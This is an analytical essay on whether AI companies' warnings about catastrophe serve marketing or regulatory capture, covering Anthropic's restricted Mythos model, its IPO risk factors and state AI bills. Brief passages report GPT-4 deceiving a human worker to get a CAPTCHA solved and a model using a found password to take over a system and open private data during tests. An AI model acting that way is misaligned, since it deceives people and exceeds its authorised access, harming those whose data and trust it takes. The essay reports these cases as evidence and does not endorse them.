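More than 40 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

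Mythos was also a paid product. Anthropic set a price for participants of $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model on general sale. The participants include some of the world's biggest software buyers, whom a marketing campaign would target, but they also maintain much of the software that most needed fixing, so a company acting only in the public interest would have invited many of them too.

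The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models". In the institute's capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had ever done.

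The simulated network had no staff defending it and no security monitoring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* therefore stressed that Mythos could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. The tests confirmed Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but did not show that it could have brought down a well-run bank.

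A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The earlier version had completed the company-network attack in three of ten attempts, so the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The success on the second simulation is harder to attribute to luck.

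The institute also shortened its estimate of how long AI's hacking abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. That raised the estimated yearly growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic had been right about the danger, but within weeks it was no longer the only company with such a model.

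### "Fear-based marketing"

Altman accused Anthropic on a podcast of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had an obvious interest in playing down the achievement.

He had a point about the presentation. Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for withholding it, so the warning was also a boast. But a company that withholds a model because it is good at hacking can hardly explain why without saying so.

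The British tests show that Anthropic didn't invent or greatly exaggerate the ability. Anthropic may still have publicized it as marketing, just as a carmaker publishes genuine crash-test results to sell cars. Critics could complain about both exaggeration and publicity with GPT-2, but with Mythos they can complain mainly about the publicity.

A better test of the motive is whether Anthropic would have restricted Mythos if nobody outside the company would have heard about it. The restriction turned away every customer outside Glasswing, which looks expensive. But Anthropic later admitted to investors that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need, and a company short of computers loses less by limiting who can buy an expensive model. The restriction is therefore some evidence that Anthropic was worried about misuse, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

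If Anthropic's announcement was fear-based marketing simply because it made a model sound powerful, Altman's label also fits his own company. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and in August 2026 it announced that Astra might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability.

A company can also mislead people about a real ability by leaving out facts. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a well-known story from GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's tests and failures. GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. OpenAI didn't mention that people had prompted the model and intervened, so the model looked more independent than it was. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

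It is fair to criticize the omission. But OpenAI reported in the same card that GPT-4 had failed at the larger task of copying itself and gathering resources without help. Someone writing an advertisement would probably have left out that failure.

### Extinction as a risk factor

A company's claims to investors are a natural place to look for salesmanship. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers preparing Anthropic's share sale would describe the possibility that "we might cause the end of civilization".

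Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that people inside and outside the company were concerned that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, writes that no other company in modern history had gone to such extremes in a prospectus.

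The sentence appears among the risk factors. American securities rules require a company that offers shares to the public to describe what makes the investment "speculative or risky". Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that manage the sale if the company misleads them by leaving out an important fact. A warning protects all of them, since a shareholder would find it hard to claim that the company hid a danger it had described. Lawyers therefore include almost anything that could go wrong.

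This makes the sentence weak evidence that Anthropic's directors believe in the danger. Even directors who didn't believe AI could cause extinction would have wanted the sentence in the prospectus, because the company's head of alignment science had just publicly put the chance at over 10%. If they had left it out and a disaster had then destroyed the shares' value, investors would have sued and cited his estimate.

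The company had a legal motive to include the sentence whether or not it attracted anyone, so the sentence is also weak evidence of salesmanship. Some of the other risks would be odd things to advertise. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning, which investors have a financial reason to care about, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

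Courts have also faulted companies for describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened. That may be why Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, one more than it had reported in July. One model used a password it had found to gain control of a system, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private information.

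The length of the warnings is also weak evidence of how much a company's leaders fear their technology, though it impressed many reporters. By Mills's count, Anthropic used 69,800 words on risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, used 50,400, and SpaceX covered all its risks in only about 38 pages, although it owns xAI and Musk has been warning about AI since 2014.

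The parts that the law doesn't require are more revealing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter to investors from Anthropic's founders. They write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" and that they founded the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The letter closely follows the three steps of the sales argument: AI is powerful, it is therefore dangerous, and this is the company that takes the danger seriously. Ortutay writes that in some ways AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is Anthropic's "main selling point".

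But the founders could have emphasized the danger much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays the danger down "quite a lot", and tries to sound like a normal company with a big mission. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, so he was likely to find any prospectus too mild. Still, the wording supports his complaint. The company writes in the prospectus that "concerns have been raised", while Hubinger wrote on social media that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

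The filing's hesitant language about extinction is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic sees such talk as the best way to sell its shares, though lawyers could have softened the wording whatever the founders wanted. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's much less hesitant opening, where the company writes that AI could bring "cures for major diseases within reach" and greatly increase economic growth.

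### Investors, customers and recruits

The warnings did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offer price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares ended their first day at just over $97, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

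Investors had other reasons to buy. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which he considered disappointing. A company growing that fast would have attracted buyers whether or not its chief executive talked about extinction. The warnings may have led some investors to pay more and others to pay less, and the share price doesn't show these two effects separately.

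Economists have a standard method for measuring how news affects a share price, called an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then compare its actual return on the day of the news with the return they would have expected:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a share normally moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 1% on the day of a warning, the share should fall 1.5%. If the share falls only 0.5%, its abnormal return is +1 percentage point, and the warning may have helped its price.

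The method needs a share price and a day without other important news, and few warnings from AI leaders have met both conditions. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic had none before 19 November 2026. Amodei published his essay after that date, on 30 November, but he also used it to announce a training delay and ask for new laws, so investors could have reacted to those instead of the warning. Alphabet's shares have traded for years, but Hassabis's remarks are a small part of the news about such a large company.

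Comparisons over longer periods have the same problem. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, so any rise in sales that autumn could have come from the model rather than the essay.

Anthropic knows more about its customers than any outsider, and it gave investors a mixed account of whether its work on safety brings in revenue. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, the company believes that building trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But it also said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that new models drove customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue.

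Companies tend to be pessimistic in a prospectus, so the admission may understate how much Anthropic earns from safety. It also concerns spending on safety, not warnings about danger. But if Anthropic had good evidence that its reputation for caution won customers, it would have had a strong reason to show potential investors.

Customers also find it hard to judge whether a company that warns them is safer than its competitors. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic reported in September that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July. A buyer can't tell whether that is a lot without comparable figures from competitors, and the figure doesn't measure how well the work went.

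A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect on customers. Researchers could show business buyers the same model, price and test results, and add a warning from the chief executive for a randomly chosen half. If the buyers who saw the warning were willing to pay more, it would have helped to sell the model. A third group could read about the company's safety measures without any mention of catastrophe, to test whether fear or reassurance made the difference.

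The case is strongest for recruitment. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and many of the company's early hires already feared AI. Someone like Joe Carlsmith would probably not have joined a company whose leader laughed at the danger. Warnings can help a company compete for a small group of valuable researchers, but these researchers also leave when they think the company isn't acting on its warnings, as Benton and Coxon did. The evidence comes from these researchers' individual accounts, so nobody can say how many good engineers stayed away because they found the talk of doom absurd or frightening.

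Critics who say that fear sells AI offer a plausible mechanism and some suggestive cases, but none of this evidence isolates the effect of warnings on investment, sales or recruitment.

### When fear is bad for business

There are also signs that warnings cost AI companies money. Some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, which suggests they didn't think it was raising the value of their shares. *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (The State of AI, June 2026) reported that the companies' bankers wanted the language of fear toned down before the share sales. The State of AI is a little-known outlet, so its report needs confirmation, but it is consistent with how Amodei and Altman softened their warnings about jobs as the sales approached.

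Talk of danger may help a young company that needs attention, then become a liability once the company is famous. The State of AI made a related point in September. It said that existential risk had for years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and had set the company apart from its competitors, but that Anthropic's directors would now have to sign a legal document on the subject.

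Anthropic listed its own views on safety as a business risk, warning investors that these could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A risk factor is weak evidence here too, but the company had already been in serious political trouble.

In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however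 the case ends, and that some customers might delay or decide against buying its products.

The dispute was over limits on what customers may do with Claude, so it shows more clearly how restrictions can hurt a company than how warnings can. But a leader who warns that AI could help a government seize control of its own people will find it hard to sell that government a model without limits.

Warnings can also scare off ordinary customers. AI is already unpopular in polls, and an office worker who has heard that Claude may take her job has little reason to recommend it to her employer. The same warning might make the product more appealing to the employer, however.

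Companies can also advertise what AI can do without frightening anyone. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls the warnings "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* urges the companies to behave like normal makers of consumer products, explaining the benefits of their tools and justifying the costs. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Willison wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws, which it had earned without OpenAI needing to withhold it.

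Newport's advice depends on the danger not being real. If the danger is real, a company that advertised only the benefits would mislead its customers. But he is right that a company that only wanted to make its AI look powerful would have easier ways to do it.

Amodei has explained why he doesn't want a cheerful campaign. In a reply to critics of Anthropic's marketing, quoted by Willison (2026) in August, he said the promise that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people think is deceptive. He thought actually curing cancer would win people's trust, and said it was fair to complain that AI companies haven't yet delivered on their big promises.

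He was defending himself against the charge of bad marketing, but his answer also suggests how a warning might help sell a product. People discount a company's praise for its own product because they expect it. They don't expect a warning that the product is dangerous, so they may believe what the warning implies about the product's power. That advantage would shrink as warnings became common, because people would learn to discount them too.

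## Do the warnings bring regulation that favours the companies giving them?

An AI company can profit from a warning that attracts no customers if it persuades legislators to pass rules that competitors can't afford to follow. The Trump adviser David Sacks accuses Anthropic of this. Judging the accusation requires knowing how regulation can help the companies it governs, and which rules the AI companies asked for, which they fought and which passed.

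### How a rule can help the firms it governs

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He was attacking the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now closely associate it with the idea.

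Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Established firms often prefer control over entry to money, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana protected railways from a substitute, trucks, by limiting loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds.

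*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay by Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules often look public-spirited. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the bars competed with them. Yandle had once reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, and was surprised that some industries feared he would succeed in removing costly rules.

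In the AI debate, a researcher who fears extinction would be a Baptist, and a company that wants to hold back its competitors would be a bootlegger. An AI leader can be both. Even if a company wants regulation in order to hold back its competitors, the warnings about AI may still be right.

Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if they stay in business, because it is better to compete against high-cost firms than low-cost ones. A company may therefore support a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its rivals more.

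There is some evidence that regulation favours large firms across the economy. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning to estimate what significant American regulations cost firms between 1970 and 2018. When those costs rose, sales, employment and profitability fell at small firms and rose at large ones.

Even useful safety rules can favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, where large companies can much more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe than small ones. Few people would abolish safety tests for that reason.

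### A $10 million rule

Suppose a law makes each AI developer it covers spend $10 million a year on testing, audits and paperwork. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first if the law covers every developer and then if it exempts those with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Everyone covered | Small developers exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
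| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. A company with $50 billion in revenue might gladly pay $10 million to put a competitor at that disadvantage. Because the exemption spares the small company the whole cost, the largest company gains no advantage over it.

The exemption can protect start-ups from much larger competitors, but it can also discourage them from growing past the threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue but takes on $10 million in costs. *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, from George Washington University's GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025), cites studies showing that American public companies bunch just below the market values at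 which stricter rules begin. It also describes research by Trebbi and Zhang, who found that the share of labour costs that firms spend on compliance peaks at about 500 employees. At that size, the share is 40% to 50% higher than at the smallest firms, and it falls again as firms get larger.

Exempting small firms usually sacrifices little because, as Bradford argues in *Does Size Matter?*, the benefits of regulation generally grow with the size of the firm. This is less true of AI, where a company with no revenue could train a dangerous model if investors paid for it. Legislators have therefore also based exemptions on the computing power or money that goes into a model. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a $10 million compliance cost would have been less than a tenth of what the developer had already spent on training.

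### Capture can also mean weak rules

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean that the companies want strict rules that keep competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By that definition, companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak.

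They conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, none of them with anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. These were the channels of influence that the experts named most often:

| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby at meetings, dinners and briefings |
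| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or supply the researchers on whom officials rely |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold some facts and publicise others |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence the press, which influences officials |

Warnings about danger could work through several of these channels, especially agenda-setting. But in most of the experts' examples of agenda-setting, companies argued against regulation, telling officials that it would make America lose an arms race with China or hold back open-source development. Most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak or missing.

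Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought AI companies weren't trying to do this, because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date now that Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Another said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a company needed "billion-dollar training runs" to compete at all, and that reason still holds. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to pay for it too.

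Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. The sample was small, and the interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some of their answers. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how many laws it changed.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the global AI summit in Britain, and found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture. The dominant story was that regulation "stifles innovation" or amounts to red tape. If the industry influenced legislators mainly by frightening them, warnings of catastrophe should have been at least as prominent. One weakness of the classification is that companies are sometimes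 right when they say a rule stifles innovation.

Companies can also use the language of safety to argue for less regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how this works with evaluations, the tests that companies run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities:

1. A company promises to add safeguards if its tests show that a model has become dangerous. It describes the tests as rigorous, so the promise seems to make a law less necessary.
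2. When legislators propose binding rules, the company replies that the science of testing is too young to write into law.
3. It calls for more research on testing, often with public money or academic partners, and this makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating AI's risks were "nascent". Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the science was young, which was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that a method can protect the public and also protect a company from regulation. They don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying about them.

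The criticism is fair when a company praises its tests to customers and belittles them to legislators. But a test can give a company good reason to be careful without being reliable enough to decide a lawsuit. The criticism is also partly answered by what Amodei wrote in 2026, that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules. If he had only wanted to delay regulation, he could have kept saying that the science was too young.

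Officials also hear from people outside the industry. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments of the same length from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies control what regulators know through public comments alone. But private meetings leave no comparable record, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

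### What the companies asked for and what they fought

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. Licensing is the kind of control over entry that Stigler described, and OpenAI was better placed than almost anyone to get a licence. Altman also said that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers. Gary Marcus, who had no frontier model to sell, also asked for an agency at the hearing, while IBM's representative opposed one.

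OpenAI had been less eager for binding rules in Europe. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials the year before, while they were drafting the EU's AI Act, not to treat general-purpose models as "high-risk", a category with strict duties. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company told them. The version that the European Parliament approved that June did not automatically classify such models as high-risk. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

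Altman's two positions are consistent if he wanted licences for future systems and light rules for the ones he was already selling, as in OpenAI's proposal for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In that case, his request to the Senate committed OpenAI to very little at the time.

SB 1047 was a better test because it was an actual bill with penalties. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let California's attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, and after legislators made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. xAI was then trying to catch up with the leaders, so a law that slowed everyone down might have suited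 him.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill "with all their might". The institute is a severe critic of AI companies, so it had no reason to flatter them by exaggerating how far their lobbying differed from their warnings. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in part to the threshold that had answered the charge of regulatory capture, because it limited the bill to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

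A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. It makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or the EU.

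| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal rules that override state AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules, wanted a federal transparency standard |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Asked for them in March 2025 |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Asked for them in March 2025 |
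| Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Supported them |

The last column concerns pre-emption, in which a federal law cancels state laws on the same subject. Companies have a legitimate reason to want it, since following fifty sets of rules is expensive, especially for small firms. But pre-emption without a federal standard would leave almost no rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei argued against the proposal in The New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

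The companies and their backers then took the dispute into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta put $65 million into separate groups that support candidates friendly to AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. In June, Amodei promised substantial additional money to support his legislative proposals.

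By those early figures, the campaign against strict rules had several times as much money as Anthropic had given to the campaign for them. If the industry is using warnings to obtain regulation, it is spending most of its political money against that goal. Lobbying has grown as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a count by the consumer group Public Citizen that found one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI.

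OpenAI fits the accusation of saying one thing and lobbying for another better than Anthropic does. Altman asked for licences, and his company then opposed a bill that demanded much less. Anthropic's lobbying has mostly matched its warnings. That consistency is to its credit, but it also makes Anthropic the only one of the four that could plausibly be using warnings to get regulation.

### The regulators they proposed in 2026

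Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Axios compared the three plans. Altman proposed the international forum modelled on the atomic agency, while Amodei and Hassabis proposed regulating companies inside the United States.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. Any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass tests in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or an authorised private evaluator would do the testing. The government could block a model that failed or have it withdrawn. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

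Hassabis proposed something closer to FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency oversees it. His AI version would begin with voluntary reviews of models before release. These reviews could later become a condition for selling a model in the United States. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent".

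When competitors all like a plan for regulating them, it is reasonable to ask what they expect to gain. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A threshold would exempt most of them, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to build its first frontier model, which is the company the incumbents have most reason to fear.

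Both plans could also lead to regulation that is too weak. The aviation agency let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Under Amodei's plan, private evaluators might depend on the developers for business. Yew and Judge compare today's AI evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which had an incentive to give good ratings because the banks issuing the bonds paid them. Hassabis's body would get all its money from the industry. Amodei's plan would reduce this risk if the government did the testing itself, but the government would then need experts whom the companies can pay much more.

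Amodei also asks for safeguards against political favouritism. An agency that can block a model can use that power to punish a company the president dislikes, and Anthropic has a particular reason to want protection from this after its dispute with the Pentagon.

Some critics would prefer no special regulator for AI. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that rules for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest firms, because those firms care most about the details and do most to shape them. He thinks courts can handle AI with the existing law on fraud, negligence and contracts. This would avoid much of the risk of regulatory capture, and it works well when the victim can sue and the company can pay. It offers little protection against the catastrophes that AI leaders warn about, because no one would survive an extinction to claim damages.

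The companies agree less when legislators turn proposals into bills. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. A few weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. If the two companies were working together to shut out smaller rivals through regulation, they would have had reason to support the same bill.

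### The dispute over open-weight models

The title of the Axios report suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic agree more about open-weight models. Both have warned officials about the risks of powerful ones. Both also sell access to closed models and lose customers when a free model is nearly as good. In Stigler's terms, open-weight models are substitutes, and the two companies would gain from restrictions on them much as the railways gained from limits on trucks.

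Amodei's safety argument is that nobody can recall an open-weight model, update its safeguards or cut off a criminal who is using it. This would be just as true if Anthropic sold no models. These limits also mean his proposed regulator would treat open models more harshly than closed ones, even if it gave both the same tests. The regulator could have a dangerous closed model withdrawn after release, but not an open one, so it would need to be much more confident that an open model was safe before approving it.

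Supporters of open models reply that these models are valuable because no one controls them centrally. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify them more freely than closed ones. Businesses also use them to avoid depending on a single supplier.

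OpenAI's position is more complicated than Anthropic's. It has released an open-weight model, and in July 2026 it signed Huang's letter in support of such models. OpenAI concentrates on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. American officials accuse Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models cheaply. Advocates of open models worry that a crackdown on distillation would also catch developers who had copied nothing.

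A rule could separate the safety argument from the commercial one by restricting only open-weight models that failed specific tests for hacking or biological weapons, and allowing the rest no matter how many customers they took from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that asked for wider restrictions would have trouble justifying them on safety grounds. OpenAI has called for a "national framework" for open models but has not explained in detail how it would work.

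### Sacks's accusation and the replies

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the technology his company was building. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. In 2026 he made the same criticism of scrutiny of open-weight models. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in start-ups, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

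Amodei replied a week later that SB 53, the law Anthropic had just supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 hurts start-ups, but a weaker one to the claim about Anthropic's strategy. A company could begin with a mild law and ask for stricter ones later, and Anthropic did ask for stricter rules in 2026. But Amodei's stricter proposal also has a threshold, and he justified the proposal by pointing to new AI abilities that outsiders have tested.

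Most of the industry's conduct also counts against Sacks. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules helped large AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator, but it says that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage.

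The heads of the largest technology companies haven't generally tried to frighten legislators either. Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Zuckerberg evidently expected the warnings to bring regulation that would hurt him.

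This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but Sacks's accusation was about Anthropic. One company can gain from a rule that its large competitors oppose, especially if it already does what the rule requires. SB 53 mostly required the kind of safety policies and reports that Anthropic was already publishing. But OpenAI and Google were publishing similar documents, so the law can't have given Anthropic much of an advantage over them.

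Defenders of regulation also point out that people with nothing to sell support it. Hinton and Bengio, for example, both backed SB 1047. Their support shows that there was a case for the bill apart from any company's profits, but some companies may still have hoped to profit from it. Sincere support is consistent with Yandle's theory, in which the "bootleggers" who profit from a law need the "Baptists" who sincerely believe in it to make it respectable.

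State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. Many covered subjects that voters were complaining about anyway, such as faked sexual images, chatbots for children and automated hiring, so Anthropic is unlikely to have been the main cause of the states' rush to regulate AI.

By September 2026 the vice-president, JD Vance, was describing AI companies as "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Companies might want regulation because it would protect them from newcomers, or because each is afraid to slow down unless the others must do so too. TechRadar's columnist was suspicious because none of the companies had named a model it would delay. Two months later Anthropic decided to delay its next training run, which partly answered this complaint.

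Anthropic has asked for rules with high thresholds and given outside evaluators access to its systems, whereas a company that wanted protection from newcomers would ask for low thresholds and expensive paperwork, and would resist giving outsiders access. Anthropic's position on open-weight models and its wish to preserve America's lead fit the accusation better. The evidence therefore doesn't support Sacks's claim about start-ups, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's commercial interests influence which dangers it emphasises.

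### Which rules passed, and whom did they help?

AI leaders' warnings probably did more to bring about the state transparency laws than any other laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The California and New York laws put their main duties on the largest developers, so they give those developers no cost advantage over start-ups. The laws may still help a company that already publishes its safety policy, because it spends little to comply and can then tell legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary. That would be capture in the weak sense that worried most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. Anthropic, however, has argued that it is time to go beyond transparency.

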